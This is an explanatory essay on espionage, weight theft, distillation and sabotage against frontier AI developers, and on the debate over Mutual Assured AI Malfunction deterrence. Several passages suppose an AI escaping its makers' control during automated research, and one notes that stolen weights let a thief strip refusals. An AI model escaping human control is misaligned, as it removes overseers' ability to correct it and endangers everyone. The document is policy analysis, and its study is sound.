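# Cyber espionage and sabotage against AI developers: feasibility and effects on great-power stability

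## What rivals could learn from an AI developer, and what they could disrupt

A frontier AI developer is a company or state body that trains the most capable AI models. Rival governments have reasons to spy on these developers because the models may affect who leads in military and economic power. Some strategists also expect governments to disrupt the foreign projects they fear most. Cyber espionage means secretly entering computer systems to learn or copy what they contain. Sabotage means deliberately damaging, degrading or delaying a project, covertly or openly. States have long done both to one another's armies and weapons programmes. AI developers are more unusual targets because many are private companies that publish some of their research and sell access to their products, and because their most valuable possession may be a computer file. Most writers on the subject are thinking of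 the United States and China.

### The parts of a frontier project

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and software that uses them to turn a question into an answer. A developer starts with more or less random numbers, feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data, and has its computers repeatedly adjust the numbers to improve the model's predictions. This computation, called the training run, takes weeks or months for a leading model and happens in data centres, which are buildings full of specialised AI chips. The developer then trains the model further so that it follows instructions.

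The organisation that runs the computation is much like any other software company. Researchers try out ideas in small experiments, engineers write the code for the large runs, and managers argue over which team gets the chips. They do most of this in email, chat and shared documents. A frontier project consists of the people, code, data, chips and buildings behind one developer's most advanced models.

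What a rival government could learn depends on which part of an AI developer it spies on. Staff and their workplace software could reveal when the next training run starts, how large it will be, how the last one turned out, and how much of the research AI systems already do. This may be the most urgent information for a government afraid of being overtaken, because it affects estimates of how long the government has to respond. A rival that knows how many chips the developer has can estimate the largest training run they could support. Some of this information can be gathered without spying, because large data centres are hard to hide. The training data would save a rival some collecting and cleaning, and might indicate which skills the developer wants its models to have.

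A developer's code, and much of what its researchers write and say to each other, contains algorithmic insights, meaning knowledge of how to train better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, lists algorithms as one of three main inputs to a modern model, alongside computing power and data. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard halved about every eight months. On that trend, a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs about eight times the computing power to match a competitor, because the requirement halves three times in two years. Stolen insights could close that gap without additional chips.

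Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of how much good methods can achieve with scarce hardware. Its V3 and R1 models rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the computing power. The often-quoted cost of 5.6 million dollars covers only V3's final training run, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over 500 million. Even an efficient developer needed expensive hardware, which points to the main limit on stolen insights. Knowing how to train a model helps only those who have the chips, data and engineers to do it.

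A stolen technical insight can lose its value if someone else finds the same technique, which may happen within weeks, or if a better method replaces it. Some insights stay valuable for years. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its further training, would have been one of these. A rival that learned the technique before its publication would not have gained a finished model, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

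A rival that steals model weights gets the finished product. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the report, explained in an interview that the weights embody all the costly computing, data and know-how used to make them, yet cost very little to use (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). Whoever holds a copy can also use the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its built-in refusals.

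When the interviewer objected that a newer model would soon overtake the stolen one, Nevo answered that how much this matters depends on what the thief wants. It matters in a long economic or military competition, although even there a theft might bring years of advantage. It matters much less if the thief wants to do one terrible thing that the old model already makes possible. The need for computing power also limits what a thief can do with a stolen model, and it limits states more than criminals. Answering a single question takes little computing, but a government that wants the model to do the work of many thousands of people still needs a great many chips.

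### Watching, stealing, distilling and sabotaging

Public debate often runs together four things that a foreign state or company might do to a developer.

Watching a project means following its plans and progress. A government might do this with spies, or with satellite pictures, job advertisements and published papers. Watching gives the government a better idea of what is coming without disrupting the project.

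Stealing from an AI project means taking something the thief can use, chiefly model weights or algorithmic insights. The developer keeps its own copy and can continue its work, but its lead may shrink. Theft differs from monitoring in how the information is used, since a government that only wants warning does not need to build anything with what it finds. The same intrusion can serve both purposes, as when a document gives both the date of a training run and the method.

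Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. It needs no break-in, because the developer already offers the stronger model to the public or to paying customers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but the dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of use. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six companies, including Alibaba, in a joint advisory on the copying of American models by Chinese developers. The agencies thought it likely that the Chinese government knew about the copying.

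These accusations come from a competitor and a rival government, and they concern copying, which is different from the espionage that worries strategists. Distillation can reproduce much of what a released model does, and the agencies believe it cuts the copier's development time and costs. It reveals almost nothing about a developer's unreleased models or its plans for the next one.

Sabotage sets a project back. It ranges from covert interference that spoils a training run to an open attack that wrecks a data centre. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, warned that slow and barely detectable sabotage could put a project substantially behind by leaving it with underperforming models and wasted resources. The saboteur gains time if the damage lasts, but no new capability.

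Espionage and sabotage can begin with the same access. An intruder who breaks into a developer's systems to read files may later be able to alter or delete them, or may keep the access in reserve for a crisis. A would-be saboteur can also learn from reading what the project depends on. Thiergart made a similar point about theft, arguing that a company that loses its algorithmic secrets is open to better-informed sabotage. Read access still falls short of the ability to do lasting damage, and many spies never want to do any. But when a developer finds an intruder in its network, the developer and its government may have no way to tell whether the intruder intends sabotage.

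### The five security levels

How hard any of this is depends on who is trying. RAND's 2024 report introduced a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that has since become common shorthand in the field. Each level corresponds to the most capable attacker that a developer can probably keep from its model weights:

- SL1 is enough to stop amateurs, up to roughly one person with some security training, a few days and $1,000.
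- SL2 is enough to stop most opportunistic professionals, such as one capable hacker with several weeks and $10,000, or a stronger group that is not trying very hard.
- SL3 is enough to stop criminal syndicates of about ten experienced people with several months and $1 million, and also insiders such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4 is enough to stop most standard operations by the leading cyber powers, each comparable to a hundred specialists with a year, $10 million and the resources of a state behind them.
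- SL5 is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, comparable to a thousand specialists with several years, up to $1 billion and techniques well ahead of anything public.

Each of the leading cyber powers can mount more than a hundred operations a year at the SL4 level but only a handful at the SL5 level, so the threat a developer faces from any one of them depends partly on how highly that government prioritizes it as a target. RAND also words its claims more cautiously at higher levels. It says an SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most operations at that level.

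Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since extended the scale to algorithmic insights, which are harder to secure than weights because they are spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A developer can therefore be at one level for its weights and another for its insights. Both versions of the scale cover theft and do not directly measure how well a project would withstand sabotage, though a high level would probably make sabotage harder too, since many of the same defences apply.

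### Deterrence and mutual assured destruction

Deterrence means discouraging another state from an unwanted act by making the act look too harmful to its own interests or too likely to fail. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses Taiwan as an example. The United States wants to dissuade China from invading. The red line, the act that will bring a response, is the start of an attack. The United States threatens military intervention and severe economic harm, and Beijing's losses have to outweigh whatever it hopes to gain. The threat also has to be credible, so China must believe that the United States can carry it out and would do so even if it suffered harm itself. The deterring state must also be able to see when someone crosses the line, which it can do by spying. Strategists distinguish denial, which makes the act likely to fail,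 from punishment, which harms the other side elsewhere. Mazarr (2021), in *Understanding Deterrence*, reports that most classic studies find denial more reliable, because an aggressor may doubt that anyone will go through with a punishment that is risky for the punisher. Lawrence Freedman, in his introduction to the same volume, *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research*, adds that deterrence works best with unambiguous red lines that states have established over time.

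The best-known case is the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. In *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech he gave as American secretary of defence, McNamara (1967) defined "assured destruction" as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike. The ability to retaliate after such a strike matters most, because if one side could destroy the other's weapons in a single blow, it might be tempted to try, and the weaker side might be tempted to fire early. McNamara's answer was to have forces that no surprise attack could wipe out, with most of the country's 41 missile submarines hidden at sea at any time. By his figures, 400 of the more than 2,200 weapons on alert would have destroyed over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. When both sides have this capability, neither can gain by striking first, because the other can still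 strike back. This condition is called mutual assured destruction. Strategists call a rivalry stable when neither side has a reason to strike first, even in a crisis.

Analysts disagree about whether anything similar could hold between AI powers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that mutual spying and the threat of sabotage can keep the peace, an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Critics expect such threats to fail or to cause a war. A third group wants to secure developers against foreign spies, and a fourth wants rivals to replace spying with inspections that both sides accept. The four groups disagree about how exposed developers are, what spying could reveal, how much delay sabotage could cause, and whether spying or sabotage makes a rivalry more stable.

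## The view that mutual spying and the threat of sabotage can keep the peace

The best-known case for this view comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the AI data company Scale AI. Their subject is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They proposed MAIM in March 2025, and Hendrycks defended it with Adam Khoja that September. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

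1. A state that alone controls a superintelligence threatens the survival of every rival, and a state that builds one and loses control of it endangers everybody.
2. States that see this coming will act to prevent it.
3. Frontier projects are easy to spy on and easy to disrupt.
4. A state that bids for AI dominance can therefore expect its rivals to disable the project, which gives it a reason not to try.

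### Why a rival's superintelligence would be frightening

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers to develop weapons that its rivals cannot match. They worry more about speed than about any particular weapon, since such a state could field one breakthrough after another before its rivals caught up with the first. The most alarming breakthroughs would weaken nuclear deterrence. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks mentioned AI that helps to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, and better defences against missiles. Either would reduce a country's ability to strike back after a surprise attack, which McNamara's assured destruction depended on. Hendrycks and Khoja don't think promises would help. In their example, an American promise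 to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

The United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, so total dominance by either looks unlikely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a small lead could become a huge one through "intelligence recursion", their term for fully automated AI research in which AI systems build their successors with little human involvement. In the interview, Hendrycks imagined a developer with about 200 human researchers building an AI that does their work at a world-class level, then running 100,000 copies around the clock at 100 times human speed. These numbers probably overstate the gain, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and copying the researchers does not produce more chips. But developers have come closer to automating research since that interview. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony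 Sept 2026*, told American senators that AIs write almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress for OpenAI, guessed that the companies had about a 50% chance of automating the whole research process by the end of 2028.

The same process could also end with nobody in control, because it gives AI systems broad freedom to design their successors with very little human supervision. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even the country's allies would then have reason for alarm, since a superintelligence that escaped its makers would threaten them too. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* presents the two dangers as a dilemma in which the state's rivals become less secure whether it keeps control or loses it.

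Not everyone accepts that the first country to build such a system would dominate the rest. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers a less extreme technology, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. It argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might not manage to. The MAIM argument could still hold despite much of this doubt, because it depends on what rival governments fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly says that foreign governments might be extremely concerned about a decisive American advantage even if nobody knows whether one is technically possible.

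In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives a probability of about 70% that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning either the removal of the Chinese Communist Party or the end of China as a great power. He stresses that the size of the American lead matters, and that an American developer would not win simply by reaching some threshold a week early. China would have much less to fear if it always stayed close behind.

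### Whether governments would act

Hendrycks and Khoja don't think this takes unusual foresight from political leaders. Intelligence agencies and military cyber commands already have the job of spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low. They add that many American national security analysts know the arguments about superintelligence, and that it would be unwise to assume Chinese analysts do not.

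Hendrycks and Khoja also expect ideas about legitimate behaviour to change. They think that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, and that sabotage in response would be self-defence. Few people today regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but Hendrycks and Khoja point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

There is some evidence that American strategists also think this way, at least when they imagine the United States losing. A CNAS report by Jacob Stokes recommends that American policymakers rehearse a scenario in which the United States has fallen behind and tries to keep China from reaching AGI, to explore when and how it might intervene. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that a country that has fallen behind could "try to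 sabotage the leading state's AGI systems".

The public evidence from China is thinner. Gunitsky (2026) reports in *We're all going to die?* that China's state security minister wrote in September that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. That shows official concern about American AI, but a threat to infrastructure is much smaller than the loss of great-power status. Hendrycks said in the interview that he was describing where the world might be later and did not think China was yet considering this kind of deterrence. Russia may have a stronger motive than China. Delaney notes that it cannot otherwise compete in AI, and Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in its position might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

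History offers some support for this view. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that states have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They have doubts about whether states would do so over superintelligence, because policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction, and because it is hard to picture China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state would be most likely to take such a risk again if it were clear that a rival's AIs were rapidly improving themselves.

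### What the spying is for

A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the picture won't show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to run a hundred thousand automated researchers. In the MAIM argument, governments use espionage to learn what a rival is building and how far the work has got, and so to decide whether to act.

Spying can also give a government reason not to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead states to attack too early or by mistake. A government that can see its rival's project clearly is more likely to recognise an ordinary training run. A government that knows others are watching cannot count on finishing a superintelligence before they notice.

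Hendrycks and colleagues think that visibility into rivals' AI work is easy to get, at least for American companies. They claim that a single zero-day, meaning a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, in common workplace or phone software would be enough to spy on most AI companies. In the interview, Hendrycks called the United States "basically an open book" in AI. He thought that China hardly needed to increase its spying, while the United States would do well to improve its own. These claims are about what a capable attacker could do, and the public record of intrusions is a better guide to how exposed developers have been.

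Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier projects are vulnerable to disruption because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, and because most developers have lax security. Fixing these weaknesses would take a lot of time and effort that a developer could otherwise spend keeping up with its competitors. Hendrycks and his co-authors even advise companies not to try to keep out a superpower's spies. Strategists who want closed developers reject this advice.

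MAIM requires only that states watch one another, but a state that can monitor a rival's AI project may also be able to steal from it. Delaney says theft could remove the motive for sabotage. If China could keep stealing model weights until late in an American project's self-improvement, it might never fall far enough behind to need to attack. But he adds that a shortage of chips could leave China uncompetitive even with the same models.

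### The escalation ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an escalation ladder, an ordered list of increasingly severe actions, that starts with espionage. The next rung is covert sabotage, in which a state spoils or slows a rival's project without revealing itself. An overt cyberattack comes after that, then physical strikes on the project's facilities. The top rung is broader hostilities, in which the conflict spreads beyond AI.

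The escalation ladder gives a worried government options between protesting and going to war. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to begin with mild interventions and escalate in steps, so that a rival can see that they are increasingly uncomfortable and willing to go further. The rival then has several chances to explain itself, negotiate or stop. If it instead shields its project and refuses every demand for transparency, other states learn something about its intentions before they consider drastic action.

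The argument depends heavily on options milder than physical strikes being effective enough. Hendrycks told his interviewer that if states developed effective cyberattacks, they would have little need for physical strikes. Stokes, as quoted by Wilkins, thinks that cyberattacks against AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, prefer mutual deterrence to a race, but warn that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other forms of sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. On this reasoning, a well-defended project could be more dangerous than a vulnerable one, which helps to explain the odd advice about security.

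### Measures to keep the standoff steady

Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect a stable standoff to arise by itself. They think states left to themselves would disrupt one another's projects whenever they became alarmed, with no shared understanding of what would provoke an attack or how far it would go. They propose several measures to make such attacks more predictable.

One is to make sure that both sides understand the escalation ladder. Governments would discuss which developments they would not tolerate, tie their threats to particular national security interests, and keep talking as the technology changed. The authors do not ask for exact red lines. They note that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and that no rival has taken down the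 American power grid. This suggests that an imprecise threat can deter, but the threat may not be the only reason for the restraint. Hendrycks said in the interview that great powers also hold back from such attacks because their economies depend on each other.

Another measure is to build data centres far from cities. If a data centre shares its electricity with a city, an attack on it could harm the people who live there, and their government would be under pressure to hit back hard. Hendrycks compares this with "city avoidance" in nuclear strategy, the idea that each side should aim its missiles at the other's military bases and not at its population.

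States would also have to tell dangerous projects from ordinary services. Hendrycks expects them to prevent any process that could suddenly change the balance of power between them, and the main example is fully automated AI research. He does not think that every worrying capability would provoke sabotage. An AI with expert knowledge of virology, for example, is a danger mainly in the hands of terrorists, so the superpowers share an interest in keeping it from them. Developers could still sell their products, and countries could still compete in chips, robots and drones.

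Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish fully automated research from the AI-assisted research that developers do now, but Delaney calls the line "quite fuzzy". The change may be gradual. Kokotajlo describes companies that have handed most of the coding to AIs and are starting to train AIs for the rest of the research. At some point the remaining human part becomes too small to matter, but a foreign government would have to judge when that had happened from whatever its spies could collect.

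The last measure is transparency. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed countries to fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, on the theory that seeing more would make them calmer. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021. For AI, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest tracking where chips are and having AI systems help to inspect data centres. These measures would replace some spying.

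### Why the authors call it preemption

Hendrycks says he chose the acronym MAIM largely to allude to MAD, or mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM a state disables a rival's project before it succeeds, whether or not the rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. The comparison somewhat understates the danger, since China and the United States, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons.

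Strategists often reserve "preemption" for action against an imminent attack and call action against a more distant danger "prevention". Hendrycks and Khoja can use "preemption" because they assume that rivals would see the project as an imminent threat. If a state disrupted a project years before it could produce a superintelligence, "prevention" would be the better word. The Center for AI Safety newsletter uses the term "preventive sabotage".

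A mathematical model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to explain why a state would not simply wait and retaliate. Consider a nuclear standoff first. A country that strikes first gains a prize worth V if it destroys the enemy's arsenal, which happens with probability π. If it fails, it suffers the cost of nuclear war, D. It also pays a fixed cost, I, in either case. The strike breaks even when the prize is worth

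V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. If the strike has an even chance of success, the prize must be worth 102 before striking makes sense. If it has one chance in ten, the prize must be worth 910. Submarines that nobody can find push π, the chance of success, towards zero. Hardly any prize is then large enough to justify a strike, so each side can wait without much fear of being struck first.

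Waiting offers no such safety in the race to AGI. The model assumes that a state with an AGI under its control dominates the other side completely, leaving it unable to retaliate. If the leader loses control of its AGI, both sides are ruined. *Strategic Preemption* therefore treats the race as one where deterrence fails. Hendrycks and Khoja try to preserve deterrence by having the trailing state threaten to act earlier, while it still can. Complete dominance is a strong assumption, and CNAS would not accept it. The less complete the dominance, the longer a state could safely wait before acting.

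Moving the threat forward makes some things easier. A state does not need weapons that can survive a first strike, because it does not wait for one. It also does not matter whether the victim can identify the saboteur, since a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it does not know who would carry it out. Finally, MAIM is closer to deterrence by denial than to deterrence by punishment, and most classic studies find denial more reliable.

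Timing is much harder under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) than under nuclear deterrence. An American submarine commander in 1967 needed only to stay hidden and be able to fire back, whatever Soviet scientists were working on. A government relying on MAIM has to know roughly how close its rival is to superintelligence. If it attacks too late, it achieves nothing, and if it attacks too early, it may start a conflict over a project that was never going to succeed. It also has to choose between concealing its role and warning its rival. Covert sabotage can slow a project down, but it will not serve as a warning if the developer mistakes it for an ordinary fault.

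### A temporary arrangement

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM would hold for "some years", until states can move to a deterrence regime whose stability they can verify. They think the threat of sabotage is the most likely way to get there. Governments will be reluctant to let foreigners inspect their most valuable projects without a strong reason, and the prospect of losing those projects might be one. A wary government also would not agree to hold back unless it could detect and stop cheating. Spying and sabotage are crude ways to do both. Hendrycks suggested in the interview that states might accept superintelligence much later, if several of them were involved or there were a clear plan to share the benefits.

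Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see a further advantage of mutual deterrence over racing. In a race, each country tries to speed up its own development and slow its rival's, whereas mutual deterrence slows both, leaving more time to make the technology safe. Delaney warns that the arrangement might not last long enough to be much use. Unless each side is confident that the other is complying, both will feel pressure to break the arrangement in secret before the other does.

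Delaney also distinguishes a forecast from a recommendation. The forecast is that threats or acts of sabotage will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The recommendation is that governments should welcome this standoff and try to make it more stable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang defend both, though they say they are not advocating attacks. A reader could accept the forecast but reject the recommendation, perhaps because a nuclear war seems worse than an American monopoly. Someone who thinks making superintelligence safe will take a long pause might badly want the standoff but doubt that it will happen.

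Delaney's forecast starts with his 70% chance that China will fear disempowerment. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that it will set back American AI development by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one researcher's rough judgements, but they include a step that the basic MAIM argument leaves out. Even if China can disable an American project, the peace holds only if the United States decides not to retaliate.

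## The view that threats of sabotage would fail or cause war

RAND published a critique of MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), in the same month that the proposal appeared. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and David Abecassis's MIRI essay *Refining MAIM* followed in April. These critics all take seriously the danger that governments might fight over superintelligence. But they doubt that a threat of sabotage would stop anyone from building it, and they worry that carrying out the threat could start the war that MAIM is meant to prevent. The essay by Hendrycks and Khoja replies to them.

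### What the threat adds to the cost of stopping

A threat deters a state only if ignoring it leaves the state worse off than giving in. Rehman and colleagues doubt that MAIM meets this condition. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state's loss is "essentially the same" whether it halts its AI programme or suffers an attack on it, because it loses the programme either way. Such a state might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails.

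How much this matters depends on how much worse sabotage is than halting. Take some invented numbers. Reaching superintelligence first is worth 100 to a state, halting is worth 0, and there is an 80% chance that rivals will sabotage the project if the state races. If sabotage leaves the state 50 worse off than halting, racing is worth

0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = 20 − 40 = −20

The state does better by halting, so the threat deters it. But if sabotage would leave the state only 10 worse off than halting, racing is worth 20 − 8 = 12, and the state races despite the threat.

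More generally, call the value of success S, the chance of sabotage p, and the extra cost of sabotage over halting C. The threat deters only if

C > S(1 − p) / p

With the numbers above, the threat works only if C is more than 25. If C is 0, as in the purest form of the RAND objection, racing is the rival's better choice even when the chance of sabotage is 99%. The government making the threat can try to make sabotage more certain, but if C is 10, the chance has to exceed about 91%. It can also try to raise C by threatening things the rival values apart from its AI project, but that would be deterrence by punishment, which is riskier.

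Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He thinks sabotage would usually delay a project without ending it, and delay may not be enough to discourage a state that hopes to dominate the world or fears that someone else will. In the example, suppose a sabotaged project still has an even chance of finishing first. Even if the damage reduces the payoff by 50, the state can expect 50 − 50 = 0 after an attack, the same as if it had halted, and racing is worth 20 overall. Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly and both continued at a slower pace. He admits that this is a small sample. The results also reflect what the players and organisers believed sabotage could do, and nobody has tried it at that scale on a real frontier project.

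Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that is determined to race, because protecting the project would slow it down and warn everyone else. This may be true, but it concedes that MAIM would not deter such a state. They add that in practice no state would race at all costs if it expected such a strong response. Critics dispute exactly this claim, and Hendrycks and Khoja give no separate evidence for it.

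Their better answer is that the threat would apply mainly to fully automated research, so a state that gives in would keep most of its programme. If a restrained project is worth 15 in the example, a state that could expect 12 from racing would prefer restraint, even though sabotage would leave it only 10 worse off than halting would. This largely meets the RAND objection, as long as foreign governments can tell a restrained project from a racing one.

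The example also assumes that a state that halts is safe. If its rival carries on, halting might be worth far less than 0, and the state could prefer even a gamble with a negative expected value. Delaney thinks a China frightened enough to attack American projects would probably agree to limit its own projects in exchange for an American slowdown. If so, the threat of sabotage works best when combined with an offer of mutual limits.

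Rehman and colleagues also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja regard it as self-defence. Both descriptions could be accurate, but which one the victim's government believes matters most for avoiding a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that most people today regard training an AI as legitimate business and a missile strike on a data centre as unacceptable.

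### Red lines and the speed of automated research

Abecassis drew up a checklist from the research literature on deterrence. For a threat to work, he says, seven things have to be true:

1. The other state cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. It can credibly carry out its threat.
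5. It is credibly willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the other state hopes to gain.
7. The other state takes costs and benefits into account.

He considers the first three the main problem with MAIM. Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as a red line, and Abecassis thinks this is about the latest point at which anyone could react. The step from AIs that write software, which everybody permits, to AIs that build a decisive weapon might be very short. Foreign spies would have to spot the change, and their government would have to act, before the new system made action impossible.

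It may also be hard to say when a developer has crossed the line. Each new model speeds up AI research a little more than the last, so a developer could approach full automation in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Strategists call this "salami slicing". The state of the industry supports Abecassis here. If AIs already write almost all the code at leading companies, as Kokotajlo told the Senate, then developers have come much of the way to full automation, and no government has treated any step as a reason for sabotage.

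A government could draw its line earlier, for instance at models capable of automating research, even if nobody has yet used them that way. But Abecassis notes that AI systems tend to improve at many things together. A model trained to be a better programmer will probably be a better AI researcher as well. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often find ways to make it more capable after training. An earlier red line would therefore have to cover a lot of ordinary progress, which MAIM is meant to allow.

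Abecassis also argues that the plan to improve monitoring is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. The threat is supposed to apply when a rival crosses the red line, but without inspections a state may not know whether the rival has crossed it. The state could instead threaten something unconnected with dangerous AI until the rival allows inspections, but he notes that states have good reason to resist such blackmail.

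Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, which leaves plenty of time to disrupt it. If waiting until then proves too late, transparency measures could help states agree on earlier red lines. They also deny that red lines have to be precise. Laws often use words such as "reasonable" without defining them, and people can still obey them. They agree that "AGI" is too vague to serve as a red line, but say states could start with a rough line and refine it through discussion.

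Their answer on speed is the weaker of the two. Nobody has yet observed a fully automated research effort from start to finish, so projections of how long one would take are educated guesses. Even a process lasting months may leave little time to respond. If it takes six months and foreign spies need two to recognise it, four remain for all the warnings, sabotage attempts, damage assessments and talks. The escalation ladder's gradual steps make it safer than an immediate strike, but also slower.

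They are largely right about vagueness. As another example, Delaney notes that no one has specified exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen. The comparison is imperfect because everyone involved can see a jet on radar. Progress inside a company is much less visible, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues, and two governments cannot easily learn from experience what a vague line means if they disagree about what happened.

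The critics' objections about slow and fast progress apply to different futures. Delaney explains that if AI improves itself too quickly, China may not notice in time, and if it does so too slowly, the United States may never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking. MAIM has its best chance in between, when the change takes months or years, and he thinks this middle case is likely. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written in early 2026, expects something slower. He thinks superintelligence will arrive through "a thousand incremental steps", in some fields long before others, and that its benefits will take years to reach factories and armies. That would make a red line hard to find but also less necessary.

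### How the standoff differs from the nuclear one

Wildeford and Delaney identify seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable. They conclude that sabotage of AI projects lacks four of them (a red line, visibility, attribution and a shared understanding) and may or may not have the other three.

| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | AI sabotage, according to Wildeford and Delaney |
|---|---|---|
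| Red line | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | AI progress has no equivalent event |
| Visibility | States can see an attack coming | A state may hide a project, or rivals may misjudge it |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | AI could help an attacker to pass as someone else |
| Survival | Enough weapons survive a first strike | Nobody knows whether a state could still respond |
| Effect | The attacker cannot stop retaliation | Sabotage may fail, and developers can rebuild |
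| Control | Weapons do not launch themselves | An advanced AI might escape human control |
| Understanding | Both sides know all of this | Governments do not yet think in these terms |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on acting first, so it needs neither surviving forces nor attribution, and that their critics mistakenly judge it by the standard of retaliation. They also say that nuclear deterrence has worked even though its assumptions have often fit reality poorly.

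This reply resolves the problem of survival and most of the problem of attribution, though a developer that wants to negotiate still has to know with whom. It does not address visibility or the effect of an attack, which matter at least as much to a state that acts first. A government considering sabotage may not know how dangerous the project is or whether the attempt will work. One defender of *Superintelligence Strategy*, commenting on the essay by Wildeford and Delaney, granted that several of these differences make nuclear deterrence much more stable than MAIM, but argued that the two critics overstate MAIM's problems.

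Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem is that threats of retaliation could deter the sabotage. In 2018 an official review of American nuclear policy suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese government that wanted to disable an American project might therefore decide that it would rather risk American domination than nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings as evidence that vague threats work. But if those warnings protect the power grid, they might also protect data centres, so the example supports the critics at least as well as it supports MAIM.

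A deterring state also needs the means to carry out a large attack. Mazarr, summarising objections that he and his RAND colleagues had made, says that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He adds that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could presumably stop it. MAIM's supporters think that fewer attacks would be enough. How much delay each kind of attack could cause is a technical question that can't be answered by strategic reasoning alone.

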